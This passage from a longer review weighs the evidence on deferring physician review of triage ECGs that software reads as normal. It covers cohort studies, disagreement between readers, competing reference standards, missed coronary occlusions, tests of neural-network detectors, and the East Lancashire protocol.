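Langlois-Carbonneau, Dufresne and colleagues (2024), in *Safety and accuracy of the computer interpretation of normal ECGs at triage*, compared the software's readings with emergency physicians' immediate readings and cardiologists' later ones. The immediate readings better indicate what a physician at triage would have done, which is the question deferral raises. They collected 1,220 computer-normal ECGs over a year at Charles-Le Moyne Hospital, near Montreal, and included 1,051. The software was again 12SL. Emergency physicians disagreed with it on 23 tracings (2.2%) and cardiologists on 14 (1.3%).

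Three patients (0.29%, 95% confidence interval 0.1% to 0.8%) had a relevant change in management. Physicians sent two of them for emergency catheterisation and moved the third to the resuscitation area. The third patient had an angiogram the next day.

If immediate readings led to all three changes, physicians would have to read about 350 computer-normal ECGs for each change. If 48% to 74% of readings interrupt other work, as estimated earlier, this would mean 170 to 260 interruptions. The 350 readings would take about three hours at 30 seconds each, or about one hour at ten seconds each.

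The true benefit may be smaller, because one of the patients sent for catheterisation, a 68-year-old woman, went only after a positive troponin test. McLaren argues in *Chest pain and computer ‘normal’ ECG. Wait for troponin?* that the woman's ECG was clearly abnormal, and disputes the researchers' use of a cardiologist's reading as the standard.

Langlois-Carbonneau and colleagues regard three changes in 1,051 as a very low probability. Meyers would have a physician accept far more needless interruptions to find one occlusion than there are tracings in any study so far. They disagree more about how many interruptions are acceptable than about how rare these cases are.

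### The four cohorts side by side

The last column of the table gives the highest outcome rate consistent with each study's result, which is the upper end of an exact 95% confidence interval calculated the same way for all four studies. The figure for Winters and colleagues is slightly higher than the 0.3% they published.

| Study | Computer readings included | Tracings | Cardiologist disagreed | Outcome counted | Patients with the outcome | Highest rate allowed |
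|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | "Normal" | 222 | 13 (5.9%) | An emergency physician would change triage care | 1 | 2.5% |
| Winters and colleagues | "Normal" | 989 | 184 (18.6%) | Catheterisation within four hours | 0 | 0.37% |
| Deutsch and colleagues | "Normal" and "otherwise normal" | 2,275 | 74 (3.3%) | STEMI or acute coronary syndrome | 0 | 0.16% |
| Langlois-Carbonneau and colleagues | "Normal" | 1,051 | 14 (1.3%) | Relevant change in emergency management | 3 | 0.83% |

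Cardiologists disagreed with the software 14 times as often in the study by Winters and colleagues as in the one near Montreal, but serious outcomes varied much less between studies. At least three of the four hospitals used the same program, so much of the gap in disagreement rates probably comes from differences between the cardiologists or in what the researchers counted as a disagreement.

The four studies found two emergency catheterisations among 4,537 tracings, or about one in 2,300. This total is rough because the researchers looked for different outcomes. If one occlusion were missed per 1,000 tracings, as Litell and colleagues estimate, four or five would be expected, and two or fewer would occur by chance about 17% of the time. The results are therefore compatible with the critics' estimate, and also with a rate several times lower.

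In 2025, Smith, Meyers and colleagues reviewed four publications in favour of deferral and objected that conventional software can label the ECGs of some patients with coronary occlusions completely normal. Stanley (2025) examined computer readings in East Lancashire, England, after some British hospitals had stopped requiring clinicians to interpret certain ECGs.

### Which hospitals and patients the results apply to

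Most of these results concern one program, Marquette 12SL. Meyers describes a man in his early forties with chest pain. A different program, the Glasgow algorithm, labelled his ECG normal even though it had measured enough ST elevation in leads V1 and V2 to meet STEMI criteria. The paramedic and the emergency physician read the tracing anyway and sent him for catheterisation, which showed a complete blockage of the main artery at the front of the heart. This is a single case, and a separate cohort study would be needed to find out how often the Glasgow program makes this mistake.

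Newer software would need its own studies too. *Automatic triage of twelve-lead electrocardiograms using deep convolutional neural networks* describes DELTAnet, a neural network that sorted ECGs from 1,061 patients in hospital departments other than cardiology. It missed none that required a change in treatment or referral to a cardiologist. The result is encouraging for neural networks, but it came from a different group of patients and does not measure the accuracy of the rule-based programs that most of the cohort studies tested.

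Even with the same program, studies differ in which statements they accept as normal. Smith, Meyers and colleagues note that one of the four publications they reviewed also included "normal sinus rhythm with sinus arrhythmia", a regular variation in heart rate that is usually harmless. A hospital that follows Hughes and colleagues would defer review of only "normal" tracings, while one that follows Deutsch and colleagues would also defer review of "otherwise normal" ones. Of the four cohorts, only Deutsch and colleagues' included "otherwise normal" tracings.

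The patients were mostly at low risk. In Massachusetts their median age was 47, and 98.6% were not admitted to hospital. This is partly expected, because a normal ECG makes serious heart disease less likely, and deferral would apply to such patients. But their triage protocol also called for an ECG for many complaints besides chest pain. A department that recorded ECGs only for older people with chest pain would find heart attacks in a larger share of its patients with computer-normal ECGs, so the same software would have a lower NPV there.

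Each study also had too few patients or too little follow-up to establish how often the software misses an occlusion. In *Four patients with chest pain and ‘normal’ ECG*, McLaren objects that several of the studies were short and relied on cardiologists' readings or emergency angiography instead of patients' outcomes. This criticism applies less to Deutsch and colleagues, who also checked final diagnoses, though only for the first visit.

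None of the four groups tested deferral by comparing patients whose ECGs waited for review with patients whose ECGs were reviewed immediately. In Massachusetts and near Montreal, physicians still looked at computer-normal tracings right away. The cohort studies estimate how often the software is wrong, but not how long a wrongly labeled tracing would wait or whether a nurse would repeat the ECG if the patient's pain got worse.

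Dr. Smith's ECG Blog describes a case in which no physician looked at the triage ECG. A middle-aged woman came to a community hospital with chest pain, and the 12SL software labeled her ECG normal. Smith writes that the tracing appears normal at first glance but has one clear abnormality that the software is not programmed to detect. A physician who glanced at the tracing between other tasks might also have missed the abnormality.

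## How the result depends on who judges a finding significant

The cohort studies mostly found that 99% or more of computer-normal ECGs had no findings that mattered at triage. Tabner, Jones and colleagues (2021) asked much the same question in Derby, England, in *Can an ECG performed during emergency department triage and interpreted as normal*, and their figure was 53%. The difference comes less from the software than from how each study decided that a finding was significant.

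### Two physicians and forty tracings in Derby

Tabner and colleagues searched a year of records at the Royal Derby Hospital for triage ECGs that the computer had read as normal in patients without chest pain, and picked 40 at random. Two emergency physicians judged whether each tracing required a change in triage management, without knowing the patient's details, the computer's reading or the outcome. At least one physician wanted a change for 48% of the tracings (19 of 40), and both did for 13% (5 of 40). Neither wanted one for the other 21, which gives the NPV of 53% (95% confidence interval 37% to 67%). Tabner and colleagues concluded that emergency physicians should still see every triage ECG immediately.

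The two physicians agreed on 26 of the 40 tracings, or 65%, but people who answer at random also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two readers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. The published results imply that each physician flagged about 12 of the 40 tracings. Two people who each flagged 12 at random would agree on about 58% of the tracings. The physicians agreed on 65%, so kappa is (0.65 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or 0.17. With only 40 tracings, the true value could be from zero to about 0.5. Of the 19 tracings that prompted a request, 14 would not have done so if the other physician had been on duty.

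The NPV also depends on how many physicians must object. If the computer's reading counted as wrong only when both physicians wanted a change, the same 40 tracings would give an NPV of 88%. Stanley, Sonksen and colleagues (2025) used this more lenient rule in East Lancashire, in *Accuracy of machine electrocardiogram interpretation and implementation of a de-prioritization protocol*. Two cardiologists read 153 tracings that the machine had marked normal. Both agreed with the machine on 106, only one on 38, and neither on 9. The reported NPV was 94.1%, but it would have been 69.3% if both cardiologists had to agree.

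Hughes and colleagues also let a single physician overrule the computer, so that rule does not explain their figure of 99.5%. But their emergency physicians saw only the 13 tracings that a cardiologist had already disputed, while the physicians in Derby saw every tracing in the sample.

The Derby physicians also clearly needed much less reason to ask for a change than the physicians in Hughes and colleagues' study. They wanted one for nearly half of an ordinary sample, while the latter group wanted one for only one of the 13 disputed tracings. The Derby requests included "review patient", "obtain blood gas" and "review old ECGs". These are natural requests when the patient's age and symptoms are unknown, but the nurse who brings a real ECG could often make them unnecessary with a sentence about the patient.

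None of these requests shows that the patient had an emergency, and Tabner and colleagues did not link them to outcomes, so the 53% does not mean that the software is wrong about half the time. The study was a pilot, and its most useful result is probably the low kappa, because when two physicians agree poorly on which normal-looking tracings need action, an NPV based on their opinions depends heavily on which physicians the researchers asked.

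### Cardiologists and emergency physicians as judges

Most of the cohort studies relied on cardiologists, who also differ in how readily they correct the computer. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* examined readings by the 12SL program at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center from 2011 to 2023. The researchers excluded physicians with extreme habits, such as altering more than 95% of the reports they reviewed. Many of those alterations may have been minor changes of wording, but counting each one as an error would make the software appear wrong in almost every report these physicians reviewed.

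In the study of 989 patients by Winters and colleagues, the software's NPV depended on what counted as an error. It was 81.4% when every disagreement with the cardiologist counted, 93.9% when only potentially significant disagreements counted, and 100% when only catheterisation within four hours counted.

The emergency physician's immediate reading can also be wrong. Perrichot, Vaittinada Ayar and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of real-time electrocardiogram effects on interpretation quality by emergency physicians*, studied 905 ECGs of all kinds from two emergency departments and an ambulance service in the Paris area. Senior emergency physicians filled in a questionnaire on each ECG as they read it. One of 16 cardiologists then read the same tracing, knowing at most the reason for the visit. The two readers disagreed on 296 tracings, and an ECG expert decided who was right. The expert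 agreed with the cardiologist on 150, with the emergency physician on 81 and with neither on 65.

The expert thus rejected the cardiologist's reading of 146 tracings, about one in six of the total. There may have been more errors, because the expert did not check the tracings on which the first two readers agreed.

By this combined standard, 295 ECGs had a major abnormality (one that was urgent or needed serious consideration). The emergency physicians identified the same abnormality in 196 of them (66%), with a kappa of 0.59, which Perrichot and colleagues class as moderate agreement. The disagreement is less serious for triage than it sounds, because the most common major abnormality was a regular pulse above 100, which a nurse can find without an ECG. The physicians also recognised all nine STEMIs and ten of the eleven tracings that suggested another kind of heart attack.

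The emergency physicians called 434 tracings normal, and the cardiologists and expert found an urgent abnormality in three of these and a less urgent major one in 19. A physician's "normal" therefore had an NPV of 99.3% for urgent abnormalities, similar to the computer's in the cohort studies. The comparison is rough because the patients and definitions were different, so it does not show that the software is as accurate as a physician. But physicians also sometimes call an urgent ECG normal, so a fair test of deferral would count their misses as well as the computer's.

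Other studies have found lower accuracy. EMOttawa's *Computer based ECG interpretation* (2021) describes a review of 78 studies in which practising physicians read 69% of ECGs correctly, while cardiologists and cardiology trainees read 75% correctly. Solano (2026) notes in an editorial for the British Cardiovascular Society that a reading counted as correct only if it matched a single set answer for that ECG, so some of the errors may have been reasonable differences of opinion.

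Physicians agree least about the subtle tracings central to the argument about OMI. In *Human vs Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Coronary Occlusions in ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction*, Zimmerli, Dupre and colleagues (2026) showed three interventional cardiologists in Lausanne 33 ECGs that had puzzled emergency physicians. Angiograms had shown a blocked or nearly blocked artery in 13 of the patients. Two of the cardiologists each recognised eight of the 13. The third recognised eleven but would also have sent ten of the other 20 patients for emergency angiography. All three gave the same answer for only 18 of the 33 ECGs. These were unusually hard cases, and the cardiologists had no information about symptoms. Still, if specialists disagree this often about subtle signs, one cardiologist's reading is a weak test of whether the software missed any.

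### Two heart attacks and the dispute over standards

Critics of deferral have objected to using cardiologists' readings as the standard since the first cohort study. *ECG Cases 1* (McLaren, 2019) quotes Litell, Meyers and Smith, who argued in response to Hughes and colleagues that a study cannot draw meaningful conclusions about triage ECGs if it relies on an unblinded expert rather than on patient outcomes. Litell and colleagues also wanted the software to print "No abnormalities detected" instead of "Normal ECG".

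In March 2025, McLaren, Meyers, Smith and Chartier raised the issue again in a letter in the *Canadian Journal of Emergency Medicine* responding to Langlois-Carbonneau and colleagues. They argued that the gold standard for reading an ECG is the patient's outcome, rather than the computer's or the cardiologist's interpretation. McLaren uses two patients to explain the argument in *Chest pain and computer 'normal' ECG*.

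One case is the 68-year-old woman near Montreal who went for emergency catheterisation only after a positive troponin test. The researchers described her chest pain as atypical. The emergency physician noticed ST elevation in leads II, aVF, V5 and V6, but saw no reciprocal changes. Her final diagnosis was STEMI, but the cardiologist who read the tracing for the study, without knowing any of this, called it normal, as the software had. The researchers called the diagnosis contentious because her first ECG did not meet STEMI criteria. McLaren replies that she had an acutely blocked artery, and that the researchers gave more weight to the computer's reading than to the blockage.

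McLaren is right that the software missed a heart attack here. The case is weaker evidence for interrupting physicians, because the early reading did not prompt the patient's transfer to the catheterisation laboratory, although it may have sped up her care in other ways.

McLaren's own patient is a better example. A 50-year-old arrived after an hour of chest pain, and 12SL labeled the ECG normal. The emergency physician reviewed the ECG immediately and recognised hyperacute T waves in leads I and aVL, with reciprocal ST depression in the lower leads. The first troponin was 6 ng/L, well below the upper limit of 26, and would have reassured a physician who waited for it. The physician called in the catheterisation team anyway. The angiogram showed a 99% blockage of the first diagonal artery, which supplies the front and side of the heart, and very little blood was getting through. A later troponin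 was 4,000 ng/L.

The cardiologist who read this ECG without knowing the outcome reported only a non-specific "ST and T wave abnormality". McLaren argues that a study like the one near Montreal would therefore have judged the computer's reading safe. That is true if a reading counts as unsafe only when the cardiologist sees a STEMI. But a study that counted every disagreement would have included this one, and a study that checked discharge diagnoses would have found the heart attack, because the hospital recorded it as a STEMI.

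A cohort study that relied only on the cardiologist's reading would have counted the computer's errors in two of the cases that McLaren (2023) describes as correct readings. One patient had a total blockage of the left anterior descending artery, which supplies the front of the heart. The cardiologist called both the first ECG and a repeat an hour later normal. The emergency physician also missed the signs, and the patient reached the catheterisation laboratory after 145 minutes. The other patient had a 99% blockage of a branch at the side of the heart, and the cardiologist called both ECGs "otherwise normal". The emergency physician recognised the occlusion on the first ECG, and the patient reached the laboratory after 95 minutes.

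Even with the high agreement near Montreal, physicians and cardiologists could have objected to quite different tracings, as in the case of the 68-year-old woman. If the emergency physicians had picked their 23 disputed tracings at random, and the cardiologists their 14, the two groups would still have agreed on 96.5% of all the tracings.

### Which question each standard answers

The table applies four standards to McLaren's two main examples.

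| Standard | Question it answers | 68-year-old woman | 50-year-old patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist's reading | Would a specialist describe the tracing as the software did? | Yes, as normal | No, but the specialist saw no STEMI |
| Change in management | Did a physician act on the tracing? | Emergency catheterisation, but only after a positive troponin | Emergency catheterisation because of the ECG |
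| Discharge diagnosis | What did the hospital conclude? | STEMI | STEMI |
| Angiogram and troponin | Was an artery blocked? | Yes, according to McLaren | Yes, a 99% blockage |

Judging a finding significant if it changes management comes closest to the question that deferral raises, but the result depends on whether physicians actually make the change or only say they would. Physicians in Derby said they would change management for 48% of the tracings. Near Montreal, where researchers recorded what physicians did, the figure was 0.29%. This standard also misses any patient whose physician overlooked the same signs as the software.

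Judging the software by discharge diagnoses can be circular, a criticism that Dr. Smith's ECG Blog makes of Deutsch and colleagues. A patient whose ECG does not meet STEMI criteria may go without emergency treatment and be discharged with a diagnosis other than STEMI, so the software appears to have been right. Both of McLaren's patients were diagnosed with STEMI after emergency catheterisation, although neither patient's ECG met the criteria. The criticism applies to the NPV for STEMI that Deutsch and colleagues reported, but less to their check for acute coronary syndrome, which includes NSTEMI.

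The patient's outcome is the best test of whether the software missed a heart attack, but it is hard to apply to a whole cohort because few patients with a normal ECG have an angiogram. The SGEM (2026), an emergency medicine podcast, describes a workable rule from a study by Shroyer and colleagues. A patient without an angiogram counts as free of OMI if repeated troponin tests are negative, an ultrasound shows no new problem with heart wall movement, and follow-up finds nothing. Deutsch and colleagues could not have applied this rule because they did no follow-up.

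Researchers who use outcomes also have to decide what counts as a blocked artery. Zimmerli and colleagues required a narrowing of at least 90%, and acknowledged that a clot can dissolve before the angiogram and make a real occlusion look milder. Smith, Meyers and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction from Electrocardiograms Interpreted as “Normal”*, allowed for this by accepting signs of a large infarction in place of reduced flow, which added 12 of their 42 patients. They excluded five others who needed treatment for a narrowed artery but had normal flow and a troponin level that was not very high.

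An angiogram also cannot show whether the ECG had signs that a physician would have recognised. In the same study, Smith himself decided whether each tracing showed signs of OMI. The paper cites research in which a blinded expert recognised 91% of occlusions from the ECG, while Zimmerli and colleagues cite 49% for cardiologists. An ordinary emergency physician would therefore probably also miss some of the signs that Smith recognised and the software missed.

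Finally, a standard based on blocked arteries leaves out other emergencies. Of the 49 urgent ECGs in the Paris study, 29 showed something other than a heart attack, most often atrial fibrillation, a fast, irregular rhythm. Software should rarely label that rhythm normal, but a policy for patients without chest pain, like the one Tabner and colleagues examined, must also be safe for patients with these other conditions.

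## Studies that start from patients with a blocked coronary artery

A cohort of computer-normal ECGs contains too few heart attacks to show what share of heart attacks the software misses. Researchers can estimate that share by starting with patients whose angiogram showed a culprit lesion, the clot or narrowing that caused the heart attack, and checking how the software labeled each patient's first ECG. The emergency physician Jesse McLaren and his colleagues found that the software had labeled the first ECG normal in about 4% of such patients. This is compatible with a negative predictive value (NPV) near 100%, because the 4% is a share of heart attacks, while the NPV is a share of normal tracings.

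### Seven years of emergency catheterisations

Kusterbeck reports in *Computer-Interpreted ECGs Sometimes Miss Acute Coronary Occlusion* that the study began when McLaren was auditing "Code STEMI" calls, the alerts that summon a hospital's catheterisation team, and noticed that the computer had called several patients' first ECGs normal. He, Smith, Meyers and Chartier then reviewed all such calls at two urban academic emergency departments from 2016 to 2022.

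The calls led to angiography in 536 patients, 394 of whom had an acute culprit lesion that needed treatment. McLaren reports that the software had labeled the first ECG "normal" or "otherwise normal" in 16 of the 394 (4.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.3% to 6.5%).

Kusterbeck adds that 18 of the 536 patients had a first ECG labeled normal. If the 16 are among these 18, 89% of the patients sent for catheterisation after a computer-normal ECG had a culprit lesion, compared with 73% of the others. Physicians who called the catheterisation team despite a normal printout were therefore seldom wrong, although many had a repeat ECG or a troponin result by then.

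In *Emergent Cath Lab Activations with "Normal" Computer ECG Interpretations* (Strunk, 2024), emergency physicians immediately recognised six of the 16 occlusions. These six patients reached the catheterisation laboratory a mean of 80 minutes after arrival, compared with 238 minutes for the other ten. Immediate recognition probably does not explain the whole difference. The six may have had clearer ECGs or worse symptoms, and one very long delay can greatly raise the mean of ten patients.

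Two of McLaren's cases show how an immediate ECG reading can speed treatment. One patient had slight ST elevation in the lower leads and reciprocal depression in lead aVL, changes that stood out in comparison with an older ECG. The patient reached the catheterization laboratory after 52 minutes and had a completely blocked right coronary artery. The other patient had only slight ST depression in V2 and V3 and slight elevation in V6. Extra leads on the patient's back showed mild ST elevation, and the patient reached the laboratory after 91 minutes. An artery was completely blocked, and troponin later rose from 183 to 46,226 ng/L.

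In the study, physicians recognised only six of 16 such patients. Ken Grauer, an editor of the blog where McLaren published these cases, comments that he needed less than five seconds to see that each of four such patients required prompt catheterisation. But he knew that all four had chest pain and was reading a post about heart attacks the computer had missed, whereas a physician at triage sees the same signs among hundreds of tracings that really are normal.

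Deferral could have harmed those six patients most directly, and there was fewer than one such patient a year across two hospitals. The other ten already waited longer under the existing practice. A repeat computer reading would not have helped most of the 16 either, because the software never printed "STEMI" on any ECG for ten of them before they went to the laboratory. Their physicians acted on subtler ECG changes, an ultrasound that showed part of the heart wall moving abnormally, or signs that the heart was still short of blood despite treatment.

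### Occlusions that a STEMI study leaves out

McLaren considers 4.1% an underestimate of how often the software labels an occlusion normal. His study included only patients for whom someone called a Code STEMI. If nobody recognises an occlusion, the hospital usually admits the patient with a diagnosis of NSTEMI, and the case never enters the study. These patients are also more likely to have the subtle ECGs that software labels normal.

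In *Door-to-Balloon Time Outperforms ST-Segment Elevation*, Nunes de Alencar, Meyers and colleagues (2025) studied 410 heart attack patients who had angiography through two American hospitals. Cardiologists had recorded 165 as STEMI and 245 as NSTEMI. Of the 166 patients with little or no flow through the culprit artery, 54 (33%) had the NSTEMI label, so a study of STEMI patients would have missed them.

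The label matched the speed of treatment better than it matched the ECG. Of the 165 patients labeled STEMI, 160 had reached angiography within two hours, compared with 20 of the 245 labeled NSTEMI. Sixty patients were labeled STEMI without ever meeting the ECG criteria, and 58 of them had been treated within two hours. Nunes de Alencar and colleagues, who include McLaren and Smith, suggest that hospitals' targets for treatment times influence the label. A simpler explanation is that physicians who believe an artery is blocked treat the patient quickly and later record the diagnosis as STEMI. In either case, occlusions that nobody recognizes early tend to be labeled NSTEMI.

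Lindow, Nyström and colleagues (2026) found a larger loss in *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction by an Artificial Intelligence Electrocardiogram Model*. Of the 467 patients with an OMI they identified in five Swedish emergency departments, only 199 (43%) had a hospital diagnosis of STEMI. Swedish ambulances take patients with an obvious STEMI straight to the catheterisation laboratory or coronary care unit, so the emergency departments see a larger share of the difficult cases.

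On the other hand, the 4.1% in McLaren's study may overstate how often a physician reading the ECG immediately would have found an abnormality. An artery can close, or close again, after the first ECG, so some of the 16 tracings may have been normal when staff recorded them.

Deferral also applies only to tracings labeled normal, and most subtle occlusions probably get another label. Dr. Smith's ECG Blog describes a conference abstract by Meyers in which 380 of 2,000 catheterisation activations (19%) began with a non-diagnostic ECG. In those cases, a later ECG showed a STEMI after a mean of 74 minutes. But software doesn't necessarily label a non-diagnostic tracing normal. Smith, Meyers and colleagues note that when the ECG of an NSTEMI lacks obvious signs, software usually reports "nonspecific" abnormalities. Under deferral, a physician would still see these tracings immediately.

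### The published collection of falsely normal tracings

For more than ten years, Smith has collected ECGs that a computer labeled normal although the patient had a coronary occlusion. Dr. Smith's ECG Blog at one point listed 38 such cases, most of them below STEMI thresholds, and McLaren counted more than 50 by March 2025. The patients include a middle-aged woman with "heartburn" and a person whose artery blocked and reopened over the course of six consecutive ECGs, all labeled normal.

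McLaren (2024) published five more cases on another teaching site, showing that the software can also miss other conditions. One patient had a blocked right coronary artery, and the final reader had also called the first ECG normal. A second had recovered from chest pain, but the T waves suggested that an artery had recently reopened, and angiography found an 80% narrowing. The third had a potassium level of 6.5, high enough to endanger the heart's rhythm. The fourth had Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, an extra electrical pathway in the heart, and the fifth had Brugada syndrome, an inherited disorder that can cause sudden death.

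These collections prove that the computer can label a dangerous ECG as normal, and they help physicians learn which signs to look for. They cannot show how often this mislabeling happens, because nobody counted the correctly labeled ECGs from the same hospitals. Smith, Meyers and colleagues estimate that American emergency departments record at least 20 million ECGs a year for chest pain and similar symptoms. Fifty missed occlusions in a decade could come from a very rare error or from a common one that people seldom report.

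### A neural network tested on the missed cases

Smith and his colleagues used the collection to test whether newer software would have done better, and published the results in the *Journal of Personalized Medicine* as *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction from Electrocardiograms Interpreted as “Normal”*. They tested Queen of Hearts, a neural network made by the company Powerful Medical. It converts an image of the ECG into digital data and reports "OMI" or "Not OMI" with high, medium or low confidence. It receives no information about symptoms and cannot compare an ECG with an earlier one.

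The researchers reviewed 65 cases, most from the blog and 11 from a technician in Minneapolis who had recorded the ECGs himself. They excluded six that did not meet their definition of an OMI and 17 whose ECGs the developers had used to train the network, which left 42 patients. Conventional software had called the first ECG "normal" or "otherwise normal" in 37 of them. The other five had a later ECG with a normal label.

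Queen of Hearts reported an OMI on the first ECG in 34 of the 42 patients (81%). It did so in 29 of the 37 patients (78%) whose first ECG was labeled normal, the group more relevant to deferral. Counting later ECGs as well, it flagged 41 of the 57 tracings (72%) that conventional software had labeled normal. In eight patients both programs eventually identified a heart attack, and Queen of Hearts did so a mean of 69 minutes earlier.

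The signs that conventional software missed were often those that OMI advocates teach. Reciprocal changes and slight ST elevation each appeared on 46 of the 57 tracings, and hyperacute T waves on 41. Four tracings even met STEMI criteria.

The study's choice of cases strongly favoured the network. A case could enter only if Smith had recognised the occlusion on an ECG that the software called normal, so the 42 patients exclude occlusions too subtle for him. The paper also describes the network as "expert-trained". A program that learned from experts who look for the same signs should do well on cases that one of them picked out.

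McLaren ran the network on four of the 16 patients from his study, and it flagged the first ECG in only two. Four patients are too few for a reliable rate, but the emergency physician had recognised the occlusion in one of the two patients the network missed.

The series also had no comparison group of patients without an occlusion. A program that printed "OMI" on every ECG would have scored 100%, so the 81% means little without a false-alarm rate. The researchers acknowledge the selection problem but cite other studies to argue that the network does not overdiagnose OMI. Smith, Meyers and Herman hold shares in Powerful Medical, and Herman is also its chief medical officer.

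### Tests on unselected patients

Lindow and colleagues provided the missing comparison. They tested Queen of Hearts on the first ECG of 24,511 chest pain patients who had come to the five Swedish departments in 2017 and 2018. Clinicians had already classified the heart attacks from angiograms, troponin levels and records. They saw the ECGs only for 22 patients who had died within three days without an angiogram. Smith, Meyers and Herman were again co-authors, but Powerful Medical did not fund the study and ran the network without knowing the classifications.

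The network found 243 of the 467 occlusions (52%). A computer applying STEMI criteria to its own measurements found 23%. Among the 360 patients whose occlusion did not meet those criteria, the network found 143 (40%), about half the rate in the series of 42.

The network flagged only about 1% of patients without an occlusion (237 patients), and 133 of those were having another kind of heart attack. A physician who responded to an alarm would have found an occlusion about half the time and some kind of heart attack more than three quarters of the time.

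Two other studies of unselected chest pain patients also found that neural networks detect more occlusions than STEMI criteria. *Predicting Occlusion Myocardial Infarctions in the Emergency Department Using Artificial Intelligence* tested a different model on part of the same Swedish data. The model detected 62% of occlusions, compared with 27% for STEMI criteria at the same false alarm rate. The other study tested a network on more than 4,000 patients in a German chest pain unit. The network detected 73 of 104 occlusions and STEMI criteria detected 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted, ECG-Based Triage of Patients With Chest Pain to Immediate Invasive Treatment* (2026), a summary by Powerful Medical, which sells such software.

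Results look much better when researchers start with patients whom physicians already suspect of having a STEMI. *Performance of Artificial Intelligence–Powered ECG Analysis in Suspected ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction* examined 2,523 such patients, and the network flagged 93.8% of those with a heart attack and a culprit lesion. The researchers used the ECG that had prompted the call to the catheterisation team, so a physician had already found something alarming in most of the tracings. The network also flagged 20% of the patients who had no heart attack. A hospital considering deferral should give more weight to the Swedish results.

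Even those results do not show how well a neural network would check ECGs that the computer reads as normal. Lindow and colleagues also tested the conventional Glasgow program, which suggested a heart attack in 32% of the patients with an occlusion. They did not report how many of the other patients' ECGs the program read as normal and how many it read as abnormal for a different reason. Deferral would delay physician review only for the patients whose ECGs were read as normal.

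### Why a 4% miss rate fits with an NPV near 100%

The Swedish data show how misleading an NPV can be. STEMI criteria missed 77% of the occlusions, but 98.5% of the patients who did not meet the criteria had no occlusion, because few patients had one at all. For the same reason, McLaren's study is consistent with the cohorts.

Suppose that a department records 10,000 triage ECGs, that 0.5% come from patients with a STEMI, and that the software calls 45% of all the tracings normal or otherwise normal. There are then 50 STEMIs and 4,500 computer-normal ECGs. If the software labels 4.1% of the STEMIs normal, as in McLaren's study, it misses about two:

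0.041 × 50 ≈ 2

NPV = 1 − 2 ÷ 4,500 ≈ 99.95%

Software that labeled 45% of tracings normal at random would miss 22 or 23 of the 50 STEMIs and have an NPV of 99.5%.

The assumed STEMI rate also matters. Noll and colleagues (2018), in *The utility of the triage electrocardiogram*, asked whether nurses were recording too many triage ECGs at an urban hospital in Detroit, where physicians promptly reviewed every one. They did not test the software. At a charge of $125 per ECG, they estimated that finding one STEMI cost $54,295, which implies 434 ECGs per STEMI, a rate of 0.23%. They also counted 538 ECGs in eight days, which would give a rate of 0.20% with the hospital's 50 STEMIs a year. If some of those 50 patients arrived by ambulance and had no triage ECG, the rate was lower still.

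At 0.23%, the department would have 23 STEMIs per 10,000 triage ECGs and miss about one. The NPV would rise to 99.98%.

Occlusions below STEMI thresholds have a larger effect. In Sweden, 1.5% of chest pain patients had one, which matches Smith, Meyers and colleagues' estimate for the United States. If 58% of triage ECGs come from patients with chest pain, as in Massachusetts, 10,000 ECGs would include about 85 such occlusions, or 150 if every patient had chest pain. Nobody has measured what share of these the software labels normal. The table uses either McLaren's 4.1% or the 12.5% (five of 40) that Litell, Meyers and Smith guessed for their own hospital.

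| Patients with a blocked artery per 10,000 triage ECGs | Share labeled normal | Missed among 4,500 normal ECGs | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 STEMI | 4.1% | 1 | 99.98% |
| 50 STEMI | 4.1% | 2 | 99.95% |
| 50 STEMI and 85 subtle occlusions | 4.1% of both | 6 | 99.88% |
| 50 STEMI and 85 subtle occlusions | 4.1% of STEMI, 12.5% of subtle | 13 | 99.72% |
| 50 STEMI and 150 subtle occlusions | 4.1% of STEMI, 12.5% of subtle | 21 | 99.54% |

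The totals in the last three rows may be slightly too high. Some of McLaren's patients had occlusions that never met STEMI thresholds, so the table partly counts the same kind of patient twice.

The cohort studies help show which rows are realistic. At the rate in the second row, a sample the size of Deutsch and colleagues' would contain one missed heart attack on average, and 35% of such samples would contain none. Their result of zero is therefore no evidence against McLaren's 4.1%. At that rate, the four cohorts together would contain about two missed heart attacks, which happens to match the two emergency catheterisations recorded in them.

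The last row fits the Massachusetts sample much less well. It predicts ten or eleven patients with a blocked artery, but nobody in that sample had a final diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome. Physicians could have missed one or two heart attacks and sent those patients home, but they are unlikely to have missed ten. Either subtle occlusions are less common among people who get a triage ECG there, or the software labels fewer than 12.5% of them normal. Both are plausible, since the Massachusetts patients had a median age of 47 and the Swedish patients had a mean age of 59.

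The Swedish results also suggest how a neural network might work as a second check. Among patients who had no occlusion and did not meet STEMI criteria, Queen of Hearts raised a false alarm in 0.8%. At that rate, it would flag about 36 of the 4,500 computer-normal ECGs without an occlusion for physician review, and the rest could wait. It would find about two of the six missed occlusions in the third row of the table at the 40% detection rate it had for subtle occlusions in Sweden, or four or five at the 78% rate it had in the series of 42. The 40% figure is probably closer, but may still be too high, because occlusions on ECGs that conventional software reads as completely normal are likely to be among the hardest to see.

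## Hospitals that have adopted the policy

Hospitals that defer physician review have mostly published their rules for who must read which tracing, without reporting what happened to patients. East Lancashire Hospitals, a public hospital trust in northwest England, appears to be the only adopter that has published measurements from before and after the change.

### The East Lancashire protocol

Stanley and colleagues, researchers at the trust, tested the machine as well as the policy. They collected 302 consecutive triage ECGs from Mindray R12 machines, and two cardiologists read every tracing without seeing the machine's interpretation or each other's. The machine labelled 153 of the tracings (50.7%) normal. The 12SL software labelled only 26% "normal" in North Carolina and 34% in Massachusetts, so deferral would remove a larger share of immediate readings in East Lancashire.

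| Machine's reading | Both cardiologists agreed | One agreed | Neither agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (153) | 106 (69.3%) | 38 (24.8%) | 9 (5.9%) |
| Abnormal (149) | 87 (58.4%) | 44 (29.5%) | 18 (12.1%) |

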